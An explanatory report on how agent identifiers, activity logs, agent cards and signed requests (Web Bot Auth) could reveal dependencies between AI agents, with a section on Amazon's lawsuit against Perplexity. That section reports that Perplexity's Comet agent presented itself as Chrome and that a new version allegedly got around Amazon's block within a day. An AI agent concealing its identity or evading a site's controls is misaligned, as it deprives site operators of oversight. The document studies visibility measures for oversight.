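# Agent identifiers, activity logs and tracing standards: what they can show about dependencies between AI agents

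## What agent records are, and what they would have to show

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, services or other agents, with little supervision. It fills in forms, sends messages and spends money, while a chatbot only answers. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes Operator ordering groceries, reserving restaurant tables and booking flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

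Most agents are built from parts supplied by several companies. The company that offers an agent often rents the model from a second company and the computers from a third, and the agent calls search, booking and payment services run by others. Each of these links is a dependency, whether direct or through another service. Nobody has a map of these dependencies across companies, so nobody can say in advance how many agents would stop working if one supplier did. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The broader term "ecosystem visibility" means knowing, across many organisations, which agents are in use, who runs them, and what they call and depend on.

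### One trip, many partial views

Suppose a user tells an agent to get her to a conference in Lisbon for under €600. The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and serves it to users, passes her request to a language model. The model returns a plan and a first action, a call to a flight-search service. The deployer's software makes that call, sends the results back to the model and receives the next action, repeating these steps until the agent has bought a ticket from an airline. The search company and the airline are both tool providers, meaning operators of outside services that an agent calls.

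| Party | What it can see of the trip |
| --- | --- |
| User | Her request, the confirmation, and whatever steps the deployer displays |
| Deployer | In principle every input and output |
| Model provider | The text sent for each step and the model's replies, under the deployer's account |
| Compute provider | Which customer is using which machines, normally without the content |
| Search company | The query and the results it returned |
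| Airline | The booking session and the passenger's details |
| Payment companies | The amount, the merchant and the evidence that the user approved |

The deployer can see by far the most, but Chan and colleagues point out that it may choose not to collect or store inputs, out of respect for users' privacy. A tool provider knows only what concerns its own service. The last row of the table covers several parties. AP2, a protocol for purchases that agents make, gives separate roles to the wallet that holds the user's payment details, the merchant, and the merchant's payment processor. AP2's *core concepts* add the card network and the issuing bank. One company can play several of these roles, so the number of parties varies from one purchase to the next.

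Commercial products also give each party only a partial view. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses assemble agents from templates. It found that neither the platform nor the business customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

The table omits any link between the flight-search company and a model provider. The company may use a language model to interpret queries and rank results, and it may rent that model from the same provider the deployer uses. Only the search company and its provider can see that link.

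### Identifiers, logs, traces and registers

An agent identifier is a mark that the deployer attaches to an agent's requests or outputs. The weakest form shows only that some agent is acting, while stronger forms establish which agent it is and whom it acts for. If the airline keeps the identifier it receives, it has evidence of one link, from that agent to itself. To learn such things as the agent's underlying model, tools, permissions and responsible parties, the airline needs the identifier to come with an agent card, a description that lists them.

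An activity log is a stored record of chosen inputs, outputs and actions. Either end of a call can keep one. The deployer's log of the Lisbon trip could list every model call, the search and the purchase, while the airline's log would cover the visit to its own site. Because its contents are chosen, a log may hold the full text of each exchange, a summary, or only actions above some threshold. A deployer that has promised customers not to keep their data may have nothing left after a few days.

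A trace links all the spans that a single request produced. Each span records one timed operation, such as a model call. A log might show a model call at 10:04 and a search at 10:05, while a trace also shows that the model call caused the search and how long the user waited for it. The company that runs the software normally holds the trace. The trace stops where that company's systems end unless the next company accepts the number that links the spans and passes it on. A related record, the delegation chain, covers permission rather than what ran and when. It lists in order the user, agent, sub-agents and services through which authority for an action passed.

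A register is a list of facts that firms report to one body, which might be a regulator or an organisation the firms have agreed on. It might record, for instance, that a given deployer has a contract with a given model provider. A register puts many firms' answers in one place and one format, but it need not record calls. The entry for that contract would be the same whether the deployer sent the provider a million requests last month or none.

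### Drawing the map

Such a map is naturally drawn as a dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, models, tools and the underlying services, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first uses the second. If agent A uses tool S, and S uses model provider P, then A depends on P indirectly. Tracing all the paths that lead to P identifies every agent that depends on it.

Maps follow different conventions, which matters to anyone combining them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws its arrows the other way, from provider to user, so a supplier's dependents are its "descendants". *Model Maps* (2026) also points from source to target, but its links describe how developers made a model, such as which data they trained it on. A model trained on a company's data keeps working if the company shuts down, whereas an agent that calls the company's service does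 not. The dependencies at issue with agents are mostly links that have to work at the moment of use.

Cen and colleagues built the fullest recent map of who supplies whom in AI. They started from 36 model providers, searched month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 on, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The map covers about 9,700 organisations and includes some indirect links, such as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. A hand check of 50 random entries fully confirmed 45. Four of the other five had sources that could no longer be checked.

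The entries seem mostly right, but the researchers say that public documents omit private deals. About 80% of the relationships in their filtered map rest on a single document in a given month, while the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership appeared in 35 documents in April 2026. A link's weight in this map reflects how often people wrote about the relationship. The map can't show how many agents call a model on a given day. Counting those calls requires records of them.

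### Ten agents and one provider

In a hypothetical group of ten agents, six call one model provider, P, directly. Two run their own models but use a search tool that runs on P. The last two do not use P, even indirectly.

Asking each deployer which models its agent calls shows that 6 of the 10 agents call P directly. P's customer list has seven names, the six agents and the search tool, but omits the two agents that reach P through the tool. Those two agents' logs show only calls to the search tool. The paths to P appear only when someone joins the agents' records to the search tool's records, which raises the count to 8 of 10. Coverage is the share of real dependencies that appear in a given set of records. For dependencies on P, coverage was 6 out of 8 before the join and complete after it.

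How much a join adds in practice has to be measured, and it may be little. There is some evidence from the web. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) examined popular websites in many countries and the delivery networks that serve their pages. About 30% of those networks relied on an outside company for DNS, the system that turns site names into network addresses, and following that link added 26 websites to the number dependent on outside DNS. Following the corresponding links from the authorities that issue websites' security certificates barely changed the count, which the researchers attributed to their small sample for each country.

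If P fails and three of its six direct users have a working fallback, such as a second model provider that their software switches to automatically, those three keep running. The other three direct users stop, and so do the two that need the search tool, for a total of 5 out of 10.

Eight agents depend on P, but their total exposure is 5. An agent's exposure to a dependency is the share of its work that would fail or go wrong if that dependency failed, after allowing for any fallback. In the example, each agent's exposure is either 0 or 1. Real values would often fall in between. If the two search users needed the tool for only a quarter of their tasks, each would have an exposure of 0.25, and the outage would disrupt 3.5 agents' worth of work.

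The figure of five also rests on assumptions that no record of ordinary calls can confirm. The same eight dependencies give quite different answers when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Agents affected |
| --- | --- |
| Three direct users have a fallback, the search tool has none | 5 |
| The search tool has a working fallback too | 3 |
| The three fallback providers share a component with P, and it is the component that failed | 8 |
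| P stays up but returns wrong answers, so no software switches away | 8 |

On the day before the failure, the call records could be identical in all four cases. Call records show use. They do not show the lack of a substitute. (Records from the day of an outage are more informative, since one can see whose traffic moved elsewhere, but by then the harm has happened.)

Web researchers faced this problem earlier, and it was easier for them to handle. *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018) counts an indirect dependency only where every link in the chain is exclusive, a rule that would give five in the example. The rule can be applied to DNS because a website has to publish the servers that answer for its name, so a site that uses two DNS companies also publishes its fallback. An agent's fallback is a setting in the deployer's software, which outsiders cannot look up. Staufer and colleagues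 found that nearly all of their 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that 9 explicitly let users select among providers. Such a choice is little evidence that an agent has a tested fallback that would work unattended.

Something close to the third row of the table, where the fallback shares a component with P, may have happened on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* noted that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI. Nobody has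 confirmed a common cause, and the overlap may be coincidence. Still, a firm that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve could have lost both that morning, and it could not have foreseen this from its own logs. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* reported that Cursor, a coding tool that draws on several companies' models, attributed its own problems that day to the Grok and Claude outages, which put its customers in the same position as the two agents behind the search tool.

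Agents can also share faults other than outages. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents built on the same model could share its vulnerabilities.

### Four tests for any set of records

Whether a set of records could produce the eight, let alone the five, depends on four things.

A deployer's log can cover the calls its agent makes, and a provider's log can cover the calls it receives, so only those two companies have a record of the link from the search tool to P. Some links leave no record with any supplier, for example when a deployer runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

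Records from different organisations can be joined only if they use the same name for the same thing, which is hard to achieve. Cen and colleagues began with 15,406 different strings for the actors in their documents, and had to decide whether Google DeepMind, Google and Alphabet were one organisation or three. The records also need enough detail. If the search tool sends half its queries to P and half to another provider, matching company names will show only that the two agents that use it might depend on P. Showing that a particular request reached P requires a trace that runs through the search tool.

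Access to these records may be restricted. P probably regards its customer list as a trade secret, and logs of what agents do for people also record much of what those people do. The parties with the most reason to want the combined records, such as a regulator or a deployer choosing a fallback, hold few of them.

The search company has no obvious incentive to disclose that it runs on P. A law or a large customer could require it to, or the record might be a by-product of something the company wants anyway, such as finding faults in its own software. Goodwill alone seems a weak incentive. When Staufer and colleagues gave the developers in their index four weeks to correct the information about them, 23% replied in some form, and the developers of only 4 of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. If the search company doesn't disclose that it runs on P, the count goes back to six.

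## The 2024 research proposal for identifiers, monitoring and logs

In June 2024, seven months before OpenAI released Operator, Chan and colleagues presented *Visibility into AI Agents* at a conference. They expected people and companies to hand a growing share of their work to agents, and asked what information people would need to notice and trace any resulting harm.

The paper names five risks. Agents could help malicious users by automating jobs that now take expertise, such as designing harmful chemicals. People and institutions could come to rely on agents so heavily that they can't switch off one that malfunctions. Some harms could be gradual and spread across many organizations, such as a bias in hiring agents that becomes visible only when someone compares many companies. Groups of agents could also cause problems that none would cause alone, as trading programs did when they reacted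 to one another in the "flash crash" of 2010. Finally, agents can start sub-agents, each of which can also fail. When the paper came out, there was no way to tell whether an agent had created a sub-agent.

Overreliance, group effects and sub-agents are all partly problems of dependency. The paper argues that societies need, at minimum, to know how far they rely on agents and whether that reliance is justified.

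Chan and colleagues assess three measures. Deployers would attach identifiers to what their agents send out. Deployers and tool providers would monitor agents' activity in real time and step in where necessary. Both would also keep activity logs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues set out options, from mild to intrusive, and call for more research into what the measures would do and how to limit their harms. They do not advocate adopting any of the measures immediately.

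### Designing an identifier

On a request to a booking service, the identifier can be an extra line in the request's header. On an image it would be a watermark, which a hostile user may easily remove. A deployer also has to choose which outputs carry the identifier, and might mark only significant ones, such as purchases or large requests for computing power. This makes sense for accountability, but it would leave some dependencies unrecorded. On the Lisbon trip, the airline would receive an identifier with the purchase, but the flight-search company would not, even though the agent needed that company to find the flight.

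The deployer must also decide who sees the identifier. In a payment, it could go to the bank, the other party, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or all of them. Detecting problems that arise among groups of agents may require showing it to other agents too.

Identifiers also differ in how specific they are. A unique identifier for each agent helps anyone investigating an incident, though proving that it is genuine may require cryptography. A less specific identifier is often enough for a dependency map. For example, drawing an arrow from a company's AI travel agent to a search tool requires knowing only which product sent the request, not which of its thousands of running copies. Unique identifiers are needed when the map must show which requests went on to which supplier.

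### What an agent card would reveal

The identifier can come with an agent card. Chan and colleagues group the card's possible contents into three categories: the underlying system, the particular running copy (the "instance"), and the people and companies involved. They were concerned with accountability and safety at least as much as with dependencies, so only some of the fields would help map which agents depend on each other.

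| Card field | What it would show about dependencies |
| --- | --- |
| Developers of the component models and surrounding software | Whose model the agent uses, though not necessarily who hosts it |
| Compute provider | Whose machines the agent runs on |
| Tools and services the agent can access | Possible dependencies, whether or not the agent uses them |
| How the instance came into being | A link to a parent agent, if another agent started it |
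| Dependencies of the underlying system | How developers made the model, for example by retraining an existing one |
| Sector, and number of people the agent can affect | No link, but some idea of how much a failure would matter |
| User, goal, permissions, human oversight | Nothing; these help to establish who is responsible |
| Test results and past incidents | Nothing; these help others decide whether to deal with the agent |

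Suppose that all ten agents in the earlier example had complete and accurate cards. Six cards would list P as the maker of the agent's model. Two would include the search tool but not the model behind it, because a card covers an agent's direct suppliers and not the suppliers behind them. The count of agents known to depend on P would therefore stay at six unless the search tool had its own card. Cards for every tool would raise the count to eight, but they could not show that five agents would stop, because the list has no field for fallbacks.

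The compute field may matter more than it seems, because it can show that two systems share a supplier. If each card had listed every supplier of computing power, a firm that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve could have compared the two cards before the outages of 3 September 2026 and found that both systems relied on SpaceXAI's machines.

### Watching without storing

Real-time monitoring can work without stored logs because the monitor only has to compare each action with a rule once. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages the moment they trip a filter, without keeping anyone's chats. An agent's monitor could likewise block a tool that the agent has no permission to use, or stop it leaking sensitive data, and then discard what it had read. Some cloud companies were already offering certain customers access to language models without logging, on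 condition that the company screened for abuse as it happened. (Google's "no-logging" version kept logs for 72 hours.)

A monitor that discards its data can catch only the problems it recognises immediately. Once the data is gone, nobody can use it to answer a new question, such as which agents called a search tool in the week before the tool failed. A monitor could discard the content of calls but keep a running count of calls to each supplier. The count would help show dependencies, but it would also be a small log.

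How much a log should hold depends partly on the setting. In high-risk settings, a regulator might require a full record. Elsewhere, a deployer could keep only samples, or only certain kinds of event, such as tool use, changes to memory or the model's reasoning. Chan and colleagues say that more detail makes a log more useful, but also more expensive, harder to analyse and worse for privacy.

This trade-off looks less severe for dependencies. A list of the services an agent called, with times but no content, includes the search tool that a summary such as "booked a flight to Lisbon for €540" leaves out. The list also usually reveals less about the user. Chan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that a log could label each use of an outside tool. Tool providers have their own reasons to keep such records, which can help them improve their interfaces and prevent abuse.

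Some harms don't show up in any single agent's log. One agent moving money quickly between accounts may look normal, but a vast number doing the same could crash a server or a market. An agent that raises its prices is colluding only if others are coordinating with it.

Faults that spread raise a similar difficulty. Suppose agent A misreads a fare and passes it to agent B, which passes it to agent C, which books the wrong flight. C's log shows that the fare came from B, and B's log shows that it came from A, but only A's log contains the misreading. An investigator needs all three logs, as well as identifiers to confirm that the "A" in B's log is the agent whose log she is reading. Chan and colleagues suggest using logs to model how a malfunction might travel through a network of agents. They don't name an organisation that would hold the combined logs, and A, B and C may well belong to competitors.

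### An ID for every running copy

Later in June 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described the identifier in more detail. It proposes an ID for each instance, meaning roughly one user's chat session. The ID consists of a unique string and a set of attributes, which it either contains or links to. The paper tentatively suggests three attributes for a first version: the system card (the developer's published description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

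The links between parent and child instances record which agent started which. The paper gives the example of a scam in which a user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different deployers. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs from the call records, follow the links back to the original agent and ask its deployer who the user was.

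An ordinary access key could not do this, because it identifies a customer to only one service. An ID that stays the same across services would help with the naming problem that makes records from different organisations hard to join. According to the paper, the ID might only save the police time in this scenario, because they could trace internet addresses instead.

Users could also connect sessions or models in ways that deployers can't see. If someone copied the text of one session into a new one by hand, the deployer would see no link between the two. If someone wrote a program that combined the outputs of two deployers' models, neither deployer would detect that its model was part of a larger system.

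A bigger gap for dependencies is that the paper mentions chains of deployers but leaves a fuller treatment to future work. In these chains, deployer A runs a system for deployer B, which modifies it and serves it to a user. The search tool came to depend on P through such a chain.

An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in another party's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Existing encryption and digital signatures could defend against all three, but they can't ensure that the contents are accurate. A system card with an out-of-date list of suppliers, for example, would still pass the cryptographic checks. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

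### Surveillance and concentrated power

*Visibility into AI Agents* acknowledges that its own measures could enable surveillance, and adds that agents may be easier to monitor than humans because their activity passes through a deployer. A government could demand the records, or a deployer could misuse them.

The paper proposes that deployers should collect data only in proportion to the risk, and that access to it can vary in granularity and quantity. A reader might get totals, records without names, or fully identifiable records. They might have access to the whole archive, only the results of approved searches, or only particular records for which they have shown a compelling need. An independent adjudicator could rule on requests for identifiable data. There is a precedent in finance, where the CFTC, a US markets regulator, collects identifying information on traders above a certain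 size. The paper also suggests data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how anyone may use the data.

These replies work fairly well for dependency records, because counting the agents that rely on P requires the names of companies but not of users. But if a deployer reports only totals, nobody can match its individual calls to the search tool with the search tool's calls to P.

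Limits on personal data also do little to help companies hide their suppliers from competitors. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) took up the proposal and urged governments to support agent identifiers and log analysis. They list commercial sensitivity among the obstacles, since figures on where companies have adopted AI can reveal market opportunities to rivals. Some of the data they want governments to request is coarse, such as each model host's usage by sector and minutes of downtime per month. Such figures could show that banks rely heavily on one host without identifying the banks.

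The objection about power arises once an identifier becomes a condition of service. Chan and colleagues consider using tool and compute providers to extend the measures to agents that people run themselves. If banks and booking sites accept only agents from certified deployers, users will have to choose one, even if it logs far too much or its agents work badly in their language. This could increase agents' reliance on a few companies, which the scheme is meant to reveal. Chan and colleagues warn that further reliance on a few deployers could make systemic risks worse.

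*IDs for AI Systems* raises a similar concern. Agents with IDs may prefer to deal with one another, which would leave agents without them "severely disadvantaged" and give users little choice about using an ID. Outside companies could then record an ID wherever it appears, much as they use cookies to follow people across websites.

To counter this, *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes voluntary standards, backed by open-source software that lets people attach identifiers to agents they run themselves. Its model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Services could demand identifiers only for dangerous activities, such as work with pathogens, and the law could concentrate on business use. Authorities could count compliance in a user's favour when deciding liability, instead of turning unidentified agents away. *IDs for AI Systems* would also keep services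 open to agents without IDs, though a service might limit how many requests those agents can make.

Voluntary standards would put less pressure on users, but they would also reduce coverage. Chan and colleagues accept that such standards might not reach malicious users or be adopted by everyone. Even websites adopted certificates not only for convenience but also because browsers warn people away from sites without them. How much the gaps matter depends on who is missing. A map of dependencies can leave out most hobbyists, but if one widely used search tool does not take part, the map will be wrong about every agent that relies on it.

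### What 30 agents disclosed at the end of 2025

In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) listed IDs among nine kinds of shared system that agents might need, along with others such as ways of reporting incidents and ways of undoing an agent's mistakes. The paper distinguishes the ID from two things it might contain, identity binding and certification. Identity binding ties an agent to a legally responsible person or company, and need not be public. Certification, which is more useful for mapping dependencies between agents, backs up claims about the agent, such as which tools it can access.

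They also point out that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a way of undoing mistakes helps even if few others adopt it. The first deployer to attach IDs may therefore get little in return for the effort.

The AI Agent Index gives some idea of how far deployers had adopted these measures by 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, found mainly by querying language models. They kept products that could act with little supervision, were open to the public, could be used without programming, and either attracted many searches or came from a large or prominent developer. That left 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. For each, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and a second person checked every entry. They found no information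 for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

| What the 2024 papers described | What the Index found among 30 agents |
| --- | --- |
| Agents tell the people they deal with that they are AI | 21 have no documented default of doing so |
| Requests to outside services carry an identifier | 7 publish both a stable name for their web traffic and the internet addresses it comes from; 6 use names like those of an ordinary Chrome browser |
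| Recipients can verify the identifier cryptographically | 1, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests |
| A card names the underlying model | No count; nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families |
| Deployers keep activity logs | No field for stored logs; 10 show users detailed traces of their actions, and 6 show only summarised reasoning |

The researchers did not test how the agents behave, so an agent with no documented disclosure may still disclose. The sample also leans towards big companies, so the results for smaller developers might be better or worse.

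Even so, current practice falls far short of the proposal. A published name is weak evidence on its own, because any program can copy it. According to the Index's entry for Claude Code, Anthropic published names for its web traffic but no fixed addresses to check them against. ChatGPT Agent's signature is much stronger evidence, but it identifies only the product that sent a request, whereas the 2024 papers proposed identifiers that distinguish one instance from another.

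The Index records what it could find about each agent's model, but doesn't report how many developers disclose which model they use. The finding about three model families suggests that outsiders can usually identify the supplier, though they may not be able to identify the specific model. For example, HubSpot's Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and picks among them automatically. Its customers can tell that an OpenAI outage would affect them, but may not know whether a flaw in one particular model would.

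The Index covers logging least. Its field on traces describes what a user can see, which may be much less than the deployer stores. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. If a product shows only summarised reasoning, its user has no list of the services it called.

Staufer and colleagues call their entries agent cards, and these are closer to the 2024 idea than anything the developers supplied. But each entry describes a product on one date, has no field for the compute provider, and is not sent with the agent's requests. At the end of 2025, an airline could have verified that a booking request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature would not have shown where the agent had searched for the flight.

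## Signed agent identifiers on the web and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

Signatures like ChatGPT Agent's are meant to improve on a much older label, the user agent string. A browser or other program sends this line of text to name itself when it requests a web page. Any program can copy another program's string.

An agent may send a misleading string without acting in bad faith. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent may run on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, and need to give Chromium's name so that pages display properly. Sites can also check whether a request comes from an internet address on the operator's published list. But many operators rent their addresses from cloud companies, which publish the same addresses in their own lists, and little connects an address to the company renting it.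 A secret password for each site would be better evidence, but an agent that may visit any site on the web can't arrange one with every site.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their solution, Web Bot Auth, lets a site check a signature without earlier contact with the agent's operator. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025, and a working group of the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has since taken them up. The group's draft of September 2026 is still a work in progress.

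The protocol uses HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. For the Lisbon booking it would work like this:

1. The deployer creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent prepares its request to the airline and chooses which parts to sign. These have to include the airline's site name or the full address of the page, as well as the address where the deployer publishes its keys.
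3. The agent computes a signature from those parts with the private key, and adds it to the request.
4. The airline downloads the public key, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature. Without the private key, nobody could feasibly have produced a signature that passes.
5. The airline decides whether to serve the request, limit it or refuse it.

The request below follows Meunier and Major's own example, with shortened values:

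| Part of the request | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| `GET /flights/lisbon` | Asks for a page |
| `Host: airline.example` | Names the site |
| `Signature-Agent: sig="deployer.example"` | Gives the place where the deployer publishes its keys (a real request has the full web address) |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");` | Lists the signed parts, here the site's name and the line above |
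| `created=1700000000; expires=1700011111;` | Sets the period of validity, about three hours |
| `keyid="ba3e64==";` | Gives a fingerprint of the public key, so that the airline can pick the right one |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | Marks the signature as belonging to this protocol |
| `Signature: sig=abc==` | Carries the signature itself |

This signature covers the airline's name but not the page address. Anyone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same airline until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and the type of request. The body of the request, which usually contains the details of a purchase, stays unsigned unless the agent also signs a digest of it. An airline that kept only the signature from the example could show that the deployer's agent had contacted it, but not what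 the agent had ordered.

### What a site learns from a signature

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from the deployer's address signed those parts of the request. If the airline already knows whose address it is, the signature will usually show which company operates the agent. Meunier and Major are more cautious, saying that a signature doesn't prove who operates the agent, that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. The protocol is for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

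The signature gives a dependency map one fairly reliable arrow, from the agent to the airline. It also helps with the naming problem, because every site that checks the signature can log the same address for the same agent. Meunier and Major advise a company to give its two agents separate keys and addresses if it wants sites to tell them apart. A signature can therefore identify a product as well as a company, but not the user, the model or the tools behind the agent.

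In the earlier example of ten agents, signatures would confirm that two of them call the search tool. The tool might sign its own requests to the model provider P, but only P would see those signatures. Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request, and a later signature can cover an earlier one. Such signatures could show that a request passed through another company's gateway, but they would not connect the agents to P, because the search tool sends P a new request.

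Websites can leave signature checking to a company whose servers sit between them and their visitors, such as Cloudflare. The company can then share downloaded keys among many sites. It could also see which agents visit which of its customers, a broader view than any one deployer or airline has. Cloudflare's records might come closer than anyone else's to a combined record of the first link in each chain, though they would be private and would omit every site that Cloudflare doesn't serve.

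Signing also creates a dependency on the deployer's key page. If the page goes down, sites without a saved copy of the key can't attribute the agent's requests to the deployer. Meunier and Major warn that a single failure would affect many sites at once, because saved copies that expire in the same period can't be renewed. To limit the damage, they forbid sites to discard a saved key just because a download failed. If the airline turns away agents it can't identify, a fault on the key page could still stop the Lisbon booking, even if the model, the search tool and the airline all work normally.

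### Cards, registries and adoption

A signature could lead to more information than a key. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, describes a card with the agent's identity, its purpose, the rate at which it expects to send requests, and its keys. Sites could find agents through registries, which in Meunier and Major's account are lists of key addresses. The site would still fetch the keys itself, so it would not have to trust the registry's copy. (It would have to trust the list, unless the registry kept an append-only log of its changes.)

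Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 to let agents from different companies hand work to one another. It has a different kind of card, which describes an agent's skills, how to reach it and how to log in. Other agents can read the card before sending that agent a job. In the Lisbon example, the flight-search company could publish such a card to attract other companies' agents, while the Web Bot Auth card would describe the travel agent to the airline.

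Neither card is much use for declaring dependencies. The required fields of an Agent2Agent card do not include the underlying model or the outside services that the agent calls, so the search company could complete its card honestly without mentioning P. A registry of all these cards would be a useful catalogue of agents, but it would show few of the dependencies between them. To record more of them, someone would have to add fields for suppliers, and companies would have to fill in those fields and keep them up to date.

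Adoption was low at the end of 2025, when ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Meunier and Major mention that some operators still send a form of the signature from earlier drafts of the protocol, but this doesn't show how much agent traffic carries a signature.

### Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself

Web Bot Auth depends on operators wanting websites to recognise their agents. Perplexity, an AI search company, did not want Amazon to recognise its shopping agent, and the two companies have been in court over this since November 2025.

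The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The requests to Amazon come from the user's browser, so without a label, Amazon's log could look like that of a customer using Chrome, with no record of Perplexity or the model that chose the product.

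*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gave Perplexity's chief executive until 3 November to comply. According to the letter, the dispute began in November 2024, when Perplexity bought goods for its users through a few of its own Amazon accounts and agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. The complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon first put a technical block in place on 19 August and that a new version of Comet evaded it within 24 hours. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user agent string to get around the block.

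Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

Perplexity replied in a public post that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser disguising itself* quotes the post, in which Perplexity argued that the assistant visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and that companies may not discriminate against users for their choice of AI. On this view, labelling an agent amounts to labelling the customer who uses it.

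The argument seems strongest when the agent does only what its user could have done by hand, and weaker when it adds something the user didn't choose, such as a security flaw or a copy of the account page on Perplexity's servers. Someone who sends a human assistant to a shop also can't usually insist that the shop ignore the fact that it is dealing with an assistant.

Better technology would not have resolved the dispute, because Amazon complained that Comet posed as Chrome, and cryptography stops strangers from posing as Comet. Signing is also difficult for agents that run on users' machines. If Perplexity put its private key in every copy of Comet, users could extract it and sign whatever they liked. Perplexity could sign each request on its servers instead, but it would then have to know about every request the agent makes.

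### The rulings

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon for the time being. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which had kept sending messages through Facebook after being told to stop. The appeals court soon suspended her order.

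The deciding question in the appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity said that only its users had, since its own servers never contacted Amazon's. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed the agent, and that the agent acted far more independently than an ordinary browser.

On 4 August 2026 the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the law punishes a person or company who gains entry to a computer, and that the user had gained entry, using the Assistant only as a tool. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court also read the law narrowly because it is mainly a criminal statute, and worried that Amazon's reading could make Comet's users criminals.

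The decision gives Perplexity much less than the right it had claimed. Smith limited it to the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that counts as access. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The decision does not require Amazon to admit agents or settle whether an agent has to identify itself.

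Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon now relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, the factual basis of the August decision may change.

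Perplexity asked Chesney's court to dismiss the new complaint. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the judge had removed parts of it but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The court has not issued a final judgment on either side's main argument.

### Blocking, charging and steering

Smith wrote that the label Amazon wanted would have let it block the Assistant. A site that recognises an agent could also charge it for entry or show it different products from those a human would see. Meunier and Major list providing different content to bots among the uses of their protocol. Different content can help the user, for instance if the site gives the agent plain data instead of a page full of pictures, but it could also mean higher prices or sponsored products at the top.

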